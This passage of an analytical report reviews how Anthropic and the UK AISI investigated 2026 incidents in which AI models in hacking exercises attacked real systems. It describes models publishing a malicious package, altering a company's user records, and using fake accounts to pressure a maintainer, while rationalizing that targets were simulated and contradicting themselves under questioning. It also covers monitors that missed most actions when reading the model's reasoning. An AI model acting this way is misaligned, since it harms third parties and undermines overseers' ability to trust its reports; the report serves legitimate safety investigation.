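| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Downloaded and changed the company's user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command to abort the task didn't work | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's data | The model used up its token budget |

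Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion by its own models. It overlooked the fourth until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and says it exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. Under NASA's definitions, "proximate cause" better fits the attacks, because they directly produced the harm. Anthropic divides the behavioural failure into biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

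### From July to September

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulations. It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved, had stopped on its own.

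The July account included evidence against this reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic criticized how far the model had gone but still described the belief as sincere.

By August 31, Anthropic had partly changed its position. It identified motivated reasoning and recklessness as alignment failures, but said only that the models "may have" interpreted evidence in ways that preserved their belief. On September 9, it withdrew the July claim.

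The transcripts had not changed between July and September, but in July Anthropic had no test of whether the stated reason was driving the behaviour. A model's stated reasons sometimes don't drive what it does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reran models in fictional scenarios where they resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had only a small effect on whether blackmail followed.

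### Did Mythos 5's belief matter?

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that a system was real. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident (the text returned after an action), one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and ignored the question of whether the system was real in 27%.

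The copies were asked a direct question, but this explains little of the gap, because even when the model took a position during the incident, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. A more serious problem is that the copies hadn't read the original prompt, in which Anthropic had wrongly ruled out internet access. A model that trusted its developer had some reason to discount signs of a real network. Giving the copies that prompt, but none of the model's later reasoning, would show how much of the gap came from Anthropic's mistake.

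Another test is harder to explain that way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. Within 200 actions that share fell to about 15%, and it was near zero when the package went online, even though the prompt hadn't changed and the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

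The model's own earlier text may have sustained the belief. The software condensed the transcript twice during the run to save space. Acknowledgement fell after the first time and rose from near zero to about 40% after the second, so the effect may depend on what the summary kept.

In the most informative experiment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from two early points in the transcript, adding signs that the network was either real or fake. At the point just before the model committed to its plan, signs of a real network raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with either kind of evidence. In one rerun, it wrote that this looked like the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

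The model's behaviour changed only when Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. With that line, the model never followed the original plan, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

Two explanations fit these results. Mythos 5 may have thought the network was probably simulated and treated anything short of certainty as permission. Or it may have used the simulation mainly as an excuse, which no longer worked once the text ruled a simulation out. Either way, the model was reckless, because it saw some chance of harming strangers and didn't stop to check. Anthropic could therefore conclude that Mythos 5 had behaved badly without settling what it believed. What it believed matters more for deciding whether it was dishonest.

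Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions gave some reason for suspicion. When it admitted a possibility of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission and said its environment was certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a "lazy hedge" when questioned and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It also acknowledged harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

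These answers can't all be honest reports of a stable belief. But a language model's answers change with the wording of a question even when it isn't concealing anything, so the contradictions are weaker evidence of concealment than they would be in a person. Anthropic found no sign in these tests that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic also read the model's activations, but considered those results inconclusive on their own.

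Anthropic's automated monitor, which uses another Claude model to review transcripts for sabotage and reckless actions, had the same weakness as the July account. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the messages, actions and results.

### How long a reminder lasts

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already been doing so. To test this, Anthropic inserted a message limiting the exercise to the hosts, services and accounts named in the task, then reran the model from points near its harmful actions.

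| Turns between the reminder and the rerun | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. The result is worrying for exercises of more than a thousand actions, where the instructions are far back in the transcript.

However, the lower figures may exaggerate the problem. The turns after the reminder seem to have come from the original transcript. If so, the model was reading a history in which it had already ignored the instruction. In a real run with a reminder, it would usually have stopped at once and never produced that history. Anthropic could check this by inserting the reminder at an early, harmless point and letting the model write every later turn itself.

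### Different models, different reasons

After its target disappeared, the internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and decided that it was inside a complete replica. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, while the model had judged 31% that way in its original reasoning. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because the research model was actively considering the question. The original run wasn't a fluke, since the model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of Anthropic's replays of the deliberation.

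Later, Anthropic suggested to the research model that it had treated evidence for a simulation as decisive while explaining away other evidence. The model conceded at least some bias in every answer. The question was leading, and a model trained to be agreeable might concede the point anyway. But agreement isn't automatic, since Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript only about 23% of the time.

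Unlike Mythos 5, the research model acted on its beliefs about whether the situation was real, at least when Anthropic wrote them into its reasoning. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognized a real company. The model stopped within ten actions in every run where its reasoning opened by saying the situation was real, in 14% of runs with a neutral opening, and in none where the opening called the internet simulated.

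Without such an opening, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, a result that overturned July's encouraging interpretation. How bad that figure is depends on whether each decision to continue was independent of the last. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have had a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which was the case.

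Anthropic also reran the research model with instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort for this same reason, and tried seven more times later in the run, but the command was broken. A working command would probably have prevented that intrusion, so of all the incidents, this is the one that configuration explains best. Anthropic has examined it in less depth than the others.

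Opus 4.7 was mistaken about whether it had permission to access the company's system. During the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorized. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the authorization did not. It rarely raised the issue on its own; in replays of key moments, the model questioned in its reasoning who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

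Anthropic then changed what Opus 4.7 read before acting:

| Added to the transcript | Reruns that touched the company's system | Reruns that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the system prohibiting access | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/48, so Anthropic probably ran each version 48 times. With that many runs, the drop from 69% to 23% is much too large to be chance. The finding that signs of a real company made no difference is less certain, because a test this small could easily miss a change of ten percentage points.

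These differences affect which fix works. More realistic evidence would have made little difference to Opus 4.7, which had already identified the company as real, while a clear prohibition worked. This supports Anthropic's August request that its testing partners state in prompts what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured, whereas a false claim can lead the model to discount what it observes.

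### Graders and edited transcripts

Language models graded most of the results. Anthropic designed the graders and read the outputs they flagged, but couldn't check every judgement by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between versions of the same experiment, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient in one version will usually be so in the other. The 79% and 1% figures are harder to compare, because one comes from a direct question and the other from a reading of the model's reasoning, but the gap is so wide that grading errors are unlikely to explain it.

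Reruns from edited transcripts also differ from the original incidents. When a rerun lasted several turns, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses. The transcripts also kept earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more. Macar and colleagues found that inserting text a model didn't write has small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with resampling until the model writes such text itself. Even so, Mythos 5 evidently registered the edits in these tests, because they greatly changed what it said about the target. Weak edits therefore seem unlikely to explain why it ignored the signs of a real network.

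Anthropic also rebuilt the situation from scratch, with an automated auditor simulating the outside world. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model correctly said that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The test can compare models, but it can't show how often they would attack when they wrongly conclude this.

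Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

### Looking for a cause in training

Biased reasoning may have helped cause the attacks. Anthropic looked for something in training that might have caused this reasoning, but found no single root cause.

Anthropic first ran its models through 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning, scoring them from 1 (best) to 10. Average scores were about 4.5 to 5.9 for models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8, about 4 for Mythos 5, and under 2 for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes this as a decline over time, although Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, averaged only 2.4.

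The scores also cast some doubt on biased reasoning as the main explanation. Opus 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5 on this scale but took a severely harmful action in only 21% of the rebuilt exercises. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different scenarios, but it suggests that Mythos 5 stood out more for recklessness than for poor reasoning.

Anthropic next searched the reinforcement learning runs for biased reasoning. A classifier flagged mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. Most often, the model reasoned that breaking a rule was fine because the tests wouldn't detect it. The rate should have risen if training had been rewarding this reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that its environments don't directly encourage it.

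That conclusion is reasonable for the habits the classifier could detect. But many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. It could learn this assumption without reasoning badly, and a search for biased reasoning would miss it. Anthropic suspects that its models may tend to make this assumption when they are uncertain. In one group of computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website was fake, though this too became rarer during training.

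The best evidence comes from a training comparison. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, with an average score of about 5.2, and trained it further with more alignment environments, which teach a model to respect limits, for example by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. The resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint.

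The first time, Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such environments and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less aligned than later models.

The decision may be a contributing factor, but there isn't enough evidence to call it a root cause. The comparison used a broader set of environments than the ones Anthropic had dropped, and at the time the two versions had misbehaved in similar ways at only slightly different rates. An easy next step would be to rerun the incident transcript with the version that Anthropic didn't release. Anthropic has already used eight other models to replay the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and all of them held back more often than Mythos 5 did.

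## What did reading Claude's internals add to that investigation?

Reading Claude's activations gave Anthropic weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. This evidence did not change the cause Anthropic published or the repairs it made. The intrusions are still the best case for judging how much interpretability contributes to postmortems, because a developer examined a model's internals after a real incident and published the numbers.

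The behavioural tests had shown that Mythos 5 was reckless whatever it believed, but not whether it believed its own statements that the network was simulated. In its August 31 post, Anthropic listed questions it hadn't fully answered, including how far the models had worked out that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. To find out, researchers looked for places where a model wrote "simulated" while its activations suggested "real" or "not sure".

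Reading activations has an advantage over the other methods because it gives evidence about the original run. Researchers can recover the activations from that run by feeding the unedited transcript back through the model, so the readings describe Mythos 5 as it was when it published the malicious package. A follow-up question interrupts the model, and a rerun from an edited transcript changes what it reads, so both give evidence about a slightly different situation.

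Even a perfect reading of Claude's internals would leave room for argument about what it believed. A model might register that a web page looks genuine without concluding that it is, much as a theatregoer can notice how real a stage kitchen looks. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### How the template lens works

Besides natural language autoencoders (NLAs), Anthropic used the template lens (T-lens), which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

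To build a template for "perhaps", researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record its activation just before each appearance of the word. They then average these activations:

t = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

Each h is one recorded activation, and N is the number of times the word appears. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to each passage and keeps what the passages have in common. The researchers can then compare the template with any activation from the incident. Anthropic doesn't specify its measure of resemblance, but a common choice is cosine similarity:

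score = (h · t) / (‖h‖ ‖t‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose activations had only three numbers and the template for "perhaps" was (2, 1, 1). An activation of (4, 1, 2) would score 0.98, so the model would be in a state much like the one it is usually in when "perhaps" comes next. An activation of (0, 3, −1) would score 0.26. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the score is calculated the same way.

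A word can score high even if the model never writes it. That makes the lens useful for finding hidden doubts, since a model could be in a state that usually precedes "perhaps" and still write a confident sentence. The lens also can't produce a fabricated account, as an NLA can, because it gives only one number for each word.

The method's main weakness is that the passages before a word have more in common than the word's meaning. "Probably" often follows "is" or "was", so its template will partly reflect that grammar as well as uncertainty. A sentence with the same grammar could then score fairly high even if the model were not uncertain.

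Outside researchers have commented more on the Jacobian lens, a related tool that estimates how much an activation raises the chance that the model will use a given word later. The reviewer in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* hoped to use it to audit Google's Gemini models, but expected many false positives and thought it would mainly suggest hypotheses. The T-lens is calculated differently but also reduces an activation to scores for single words, so the same caution seems reasonable.

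### Doubts that Mythos 5 didn't write down

Anthropic applied the T-lens to sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. The model hadn't written any hedging words in these sentences, but the T-lens showed elevated words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

The difference is small. If the control shows how often the lens gives such readings anyway, about 70% of the elevated positions would have appeared without any special doubt about the simulation.

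Another way to judge the difference is to ask how much one elevated reading should change someone's mind. The rule is

odds after = odds before × P(reading | hidden doubt) / P(reading | no hidden doubt).

As an illustration, suppose the chance of an elevated reading is 11.6% if the model has a hidden doubt and 8.2% if it has none. An elevated reading is then about 1.4 times as likely when there is a hidden doubt. It would raise a reader's estimate of the probability of a hidden doubt from 50% to about 58%, or from 70% to about 77% if the behavioural tests had already brought the reader to 70%. Neither change would be likely to affect a decision about the model.

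This calculation favors the T-lens because it assumes hidden doubt explains the whole difference between the two groups. A model can't see directly whether a network is simulated, so "probably" would fit naturally in a statement about it even if the model was confident. The doubt could also be about something else. A model that writes about using a test card on a simulated payment page may be unsure whether the card will work.

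More readings would help only if they were fairly independent. Anthropic gives no margin of error and doesn't say how many positions it compared. Suppose each group contained 234 sentences of 20 tokens. If every token counted as a separate observation, the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% would be about 5.5 standard errors, which is far too large to be chance. If all the tokens in a sentence gave the same reading, each group would have only 234 observations and the difference would be about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The real figure is probably between the two.

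Researchers could have checked the result with a quick behavioural test, regenerating each sentence a hundred times from its first word and counting how often the model wrote "probably" or "perhaps". If hedges appeared often, the model was readily expressing its doubt, and resampling could have found it without the T-lens. If hedges almost never appeared, the T-lens result was either something that the model's writing doesn't show or a false positive.

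### "This is real" in 44 actions

The NLA result is more striking. Anthropic identified 234 actions in which Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained neither the word "real" nor any questioning of the simulation. The absence of such wording matters because an NLA can easily pick up words from nearby text.

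In one example, the model wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page of Stripe, a payments company, and filled in a standard test card. The NLA described a real Stripe page with a button to pay one dollar. In another, the model was about to connect to a database using software from what it called the simulation's package index, and the NLA described the database as real and accessible from the internet. The second example is more serious because the database probably belonged to the security company that Mythos 5 broke into.

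But "real" could mean either that something worked or that it existed outside the exercise. A programmer might call a page real because it loaded properly instead of showing an error message. The NLA described one cryptocurrency wallet as real, funded and unprotected, which could mean only that the wallet existed and had money in it. A good simulation could contain working pages and funded wallets too. Anthropic doesn't explain how it told the two meanings apart, and the published examples don't make the distinction clear.

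The bigger problem is that Anthropic gives no baseline. To interpret the 19%, a reader needs to know how often the NLA would say "real" when Mythos 5 was in a simulation and correctly said so. The same calculation as before shows how much depends on that missing number:

| Share of truly simulated actions with a "real" reading | Likelihood ratio of one reading | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1.0 | 50% |
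| 10% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 5% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 1% | 19 | 95% |

A high baseline is quite possible, because a model's reasoning before a single action can run to hundreds of tokens and the NLA can describe each one. If it described 200 tokens per action and wrongly indicated "real" in one description in a thousand, about 18% of actions would contain at least one false reading. Anthropic may have required more than one description before counting an action, but it doesn't say so.

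Anthropic has published this kind of comparison before. In its plain-language account of NLAs, it reported signs that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Coding problems differ from ordinary chats in more ways than being tests, but the low figure for real conversations at least shows that signs of test awareness don't appear everywhere in NLA output.

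Anthropic also had transcripts suitable for a baseline on Mythos 5, because it had run the model 150 times through a rebuilt exercise that really was simulated. Anthropic's figures imply that in more than 90 of those runs, the model took severely harmful actions while correctly calling the whole environment simulated. If the NLA still indicated "real" for about 19% of the relevant actions in those runs, the original finding would mean nothing. A lower rate would be harder to interpret, because the rebuilt exercise may have looked less realistic than the internet.

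The internal research model was also on the real internet and called it a replica, but internal analysis of its reasoning found no sign that it privately believed its environment was real. This is some evidence against the idea that an NLA produces the word "real" whenever a model reads genuine web pages. The comparison is rough, because each NLA is specific to one model and may describe things in its own way, and Anthropic gives no count for the research model.

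The NLA gave no such signal in the other 190 actions. The absence of a signal is weak evidence, but if the model had known throughout that the network was real, the NLA might have shown it more often. The 44 readings fit better with a model that sometimes registered signs that the network was real and kept writing as before.

The behavioural tests had already shown that separate copies of Mythos 5, which had not read the original prompt, usually recognized the signs of a real system. If the NLA readings are right, Mythos 5 also sometimes recognized those signs during the incident itself, even after reading that prompt.

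Anthropic considers it meaningful when the T-lens and an NLA indicate similar concepts. The agreement is loose in this case, because the T-lens suggested uncertainty while the NLA suggested that the systems were real. Anthropic doesn't say whether the elevated T-lens positions fell within the same 44 actions. Both tools also read the same model's activations, so both might respond if Mythos 5 was merely representing the question of whether the systems were real or simulated.

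### Excuses in the follow-up answers

Anthropic also ran NLAs on the models' answers to follow-up questions, looking for signs of rationalization, in which a model constructs reasons for what it was going to do anyway. It examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, and found a stable signal of rationalization in 103 (4%). Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the model "building a justification for continuing".

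A signal counted as stable only if it appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five NLA runs on the same answer. This rule removes random errors well. If each run had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging an answer, fewer than 1% of answers would pass. But all five runs describe the same activations, so anything in those activations that causes an error in one run is likely to cause it in others. The rule therefore shows that a description is repeatable, but doesn't establish that it is true.

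Anthropic itself offers an innocent explanation. In these answers, Mythos 5 was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued the attack afterwards. An NLA that described this as building a justification for continuing might only be summarizing the text accurately, without revealing a hidden motive.

Researchers could test this explanation by giving another language model the answers, without any activations, and asking which ones sounded like rationalizations. If it picked mostly the same 103, the NLA had added little to what the text already showed. The case for a hidden motive would be stronger if nothing in the wording distinguished the NLA's choices.

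The results for the internal research model look better controlled at first. When Anthropic asked the model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. Ten of the 210 answers (4.8%) contained a stable rationalization signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model had acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped.

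How much this comparison shows depends on the number of answers in which the model stopped, which Anthropic doesn't give. Subtracting 210 from 225 leaves 15, although answers to other questions may have enlarged the group. If there were only 15 answers and the true rate of signals was the same 4.8%, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 0.048)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48.

The chance of finding no signals would then be about 50%. The group would need at least 62 answers for that chance to fall below 5%.

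However, a larger group wouldn't rule out the innocent explanation. A model that says its target is real and stops doesn't write an argument for continuing, so an NLA that only summarized the text would show no rationalization there either. A better comparison would use answers that argue for continuing when continuing is justified, such as those from a model in a properly sealed exercise.

The rates for the two models, 4.2% and 4.8%, are also suspiciously similar, given that Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour much more worrying and the research model admitted bias far more readily. The two models may rationalize equally often, or the NLA may flag about one in twenty answers of this kind whether or not the model is rationalizing.

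Outside the follow-up answers, Anthropic found a consistent signal at one point in the research model's transcript. By then, according to Anthropic, the model had established that its internet access was real but was still constructing reasons to continue. The NLA described euphemisms and a search for a final justification. But the model also argued in its written reasoning that careful, minimal use of someone's exposed cloud system was defensible because the alternative was no flag at all. A reader could recognize that as an excuse without seeing the activations.

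Anthropic reported no T-lens or NLA results for the other two models. Opus 4.7 said openly that its target was real, so there was no hidden belief about that to look for. But it also claimed to have permission, and always withdrew the claim when questioned. Internal readings might have helped show whether it had never considered permission or had noticed the problem and ignored it. Those two faults could need different training.

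### Did the readings change the diagnosis?

Anthropic fairly described the internal results for Mythos 5 as "inconclusive on their own" and only weakly suggestive. Internal analysis supplied one of the three ratings in its summary of Mythos 5. It supports the statement that the model's words may have been more confident than its internal state, which is all Anthropic claimed.

In a post on August 31, Anthropic identified the two alignment failures as motivated reasoning and recklessness, while its interpretability work was still under way. Early results from that work may have influenced the post, but it cites none. The behavioural evidence that Anthropic added in September does not depend on interpretability.

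Anthropic's fixes didn't depend on the readings of the model's internals either. It isolated its test environments, asked partners to state limits as instructions, added monitoring and expanded its alignment training. Those measures make sense whether Mythos 5 was deceiving anyone, deceiving itself or not paying attention.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, another group (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached much the same diagnosis from the model's behaviour in a separate incident. They used edited summaries of the transcript, direct questions and the model's full chain of thought. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, it said that attacking would harm real people. This shows that the model could make the relevant judgement, though it doesn't prove that it had the harm in mind as it attacked. They also concluded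 that the evidence pointed to motivated reasoning.

Interpretability's contribution to the investigation of the Claude intrusions therefore rates as *supporting* on the four-grade scale, near the bottom of that grade, because Anthropic would have named the same failures and made the same repairs without it.

Reading the internals was probably still worthwhile, because the readings don't depend on the models' own statements, which were in doubt. The readings could have contradicted the behavioural evidence, for example by showing a strong and consistent representation of a simulation throughout the attack. Instead they weakly supported it, which should make the diagnosis slightly more credible.

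Internal methods can also be useful for detection even when they explain very little. Anthropic tested whether the classifiers that normally block hacking requests would have stopped the intrusions, and scored the models' actions with probe classifiers. It reports that each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main transcripts. Any one of those flags would have ended an ordinary session. But many came before the model had reached the public internet, because hacking was the assigned task and the classifiers couldn't distinguish an attack on a permitted target from an attack on somebody else's company.

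### What would have settled the question?

A decisive result would have needed a baseline, a reading at the right moment and an intervention. If the NLA had produced "outside the exercise" for 80% of the actions leading up to the package's publication, but for only 1% of comparable actions in true simulations, that would be strong evidence that Mythos 5 registered that it was not in a simulation just before it did harm. Readings scattered across a transcript of nearly 1,900 actions are much less informative, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 44 came near a harmful decision.

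Anthropic has since adopted a scale that makes a similar distinction. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, internal evidence gets a score from 1 to 10, and only readings that connect a state to a concrete choice get 6 or more, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The published readings from the intrusions would probably score between 2 and 5, the range for evidence that is weak or has no connection to an action. Even a 6 would depend on a judge's interpretation of the readings. cheema also complains that the card gives little idea of how much awareness of a test changes what the model does.

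Researchers could measure that effect with steering. They would first find a direction in the activations that distinguishes real networks from simulated ones, using cases where they already know which is which. They would then rerun Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, suppressing the direction in some runs and strengthening it in others.

If the model had been explaining away something it registered as real, suppressing the direction should reduce the excuses. If it had sincerely believed it was in a simulation, strengthening the direction should make it stop, as the research model did when Anthropic wrote "this is real" into its reasoning. If neither change affected the attack, indifference would be the better explanation. Researchers would need to try several strengths, because moderately strengthening a feature for risky code had made Mythos Preview more cautious.

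The first result, together with a low baseline, could have justified publishing a different cause, which was that Mythos 5 had registered that its targets were real but wrote that they were not. Anthropic might then have focused on making the model's reasoning honest and relied less on monitors that read it. The second result would have restored part of the July account by showing that the model believed what it wrote about the simulation. Attacking without checking would still have been reckless, but Anthropic might have made more realistic test environments a larger part of its fixes.

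## How were the other agent incidents of 2026 investigated?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, investigated its own July 2026 incident by examining the models' actions, their written reasoning and their answers to questions. It reported no analysis of their activations. AISI and Anthropic published separate assessments of the incident on October 23, so we can compare their methods.

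AISI had asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. The model instead submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed the problem on July 28, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They then reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

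Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so alone, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Configuration explains part of the incident. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Some of its prompts also mistakenly forbade the intended route. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with this error. But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole cause.

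In August, AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic had been less careful in its account of its own intrusions, published five days earlier, where it treated Claude's statements about a simulation as sincere.

### Editing the model's notes

During a long run, the software condenses the transcript into a summary that serves as the model's memory. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI edited this summary to change the information Mythos 5 had.

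They took the summary from just before the model submitted its code change. The original called real people "personas", so they first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, or that only a coincidence of names linked the project to the exercise. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the outside systems' responses. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of editing, or 225 for each model.

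The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct. With about four clarifications, it usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 continuations. A sample that small is compatible with any true rate above about 89%, and AISI's definition of attacking includes preparing an attack.

AISI then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. The true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The instruction clearly worked much better than giving the model the facts. An explicit prohibition had also worked much better than the facts with Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's incidents.

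The 25 out of 25 result does not necessarily show indifference to harm. The edited summary still contained the model's ranked list of next steps, which were mostly about the attack. It also contained 16 clarifications that undermined this plan, so the model had conflicting notes and may simply have followed the list. AISI could test this by deleting the list and keeping the clarifications. If the attacks stopped, much of the effect would come from the model following the list.

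Mythos 5 was not the only model whose actions contradicted its statements. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked even when they said an attack would harm real people, while Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on what the models were asked. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found clear evidence of a contradiction between statements and actions in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

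### Bad arguments in one direction

AISI also examined how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. It compiled 15 kinds of argument that it judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared in the models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that gives instructions to Claude, which proves only that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although that was the actual year.

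Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than any other model AISI tested, including less capable ones, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument AISI found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. AISI takes this as evidence of motivated reasoning.

The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems that they follow the model's interests. Because the maintainer was real, a model had plenty of good arguments for "real" and needed bad ones to argue for "simulated". To test whether interests matter, AISI would need matching cases in which the maintainer is part of the exercise. A model that generally reasons poorly should then sometimes argue badly for "real".

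Another experiment avoids this difficulty. AISI asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of the 25 continuations with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of the 25 runs, a separate model judged that the new tool results were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they favoured a link in only one run. Mythos 5's answers were moving in the opposite direction from the evidence, much as they had in the incident with the malicious Python package.

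AISI suspects that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, even if that reasoning is unsound. It calls its evidence indirect because it lacks information about how Anthropic trained the model.

In a broader set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 wrote about real-world harm in 40% of the runs where it attacked. In the other 60%, the transcript doesn't show whether the model registered the harm silently or never considered it. Activations could have helped answer this narrower question. Researchers could train a probe on the direct questions, where the model states plainly whether an attack would hurt someone, and then apply it to the moments before an attack. A strong reading would suggest that the model registered the harm and ignored it, and a developer might respond by training it to act on what it recognizes. A weak reading would suggest that the model didn't use the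 judgement it could make when asked, and a developer might respond by training it to check for harm.

AISI acknowledges that chain of thought and answers to questions both come from the model under investigation, "making it unclear how to verify them". It also says it could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought. That dependence may become more of a problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

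### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic focused on the same run and also reviewed eight others. It replayed the transcript many times without real internet access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a summary of both investigations. When the replays started from early points in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a thought about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning.

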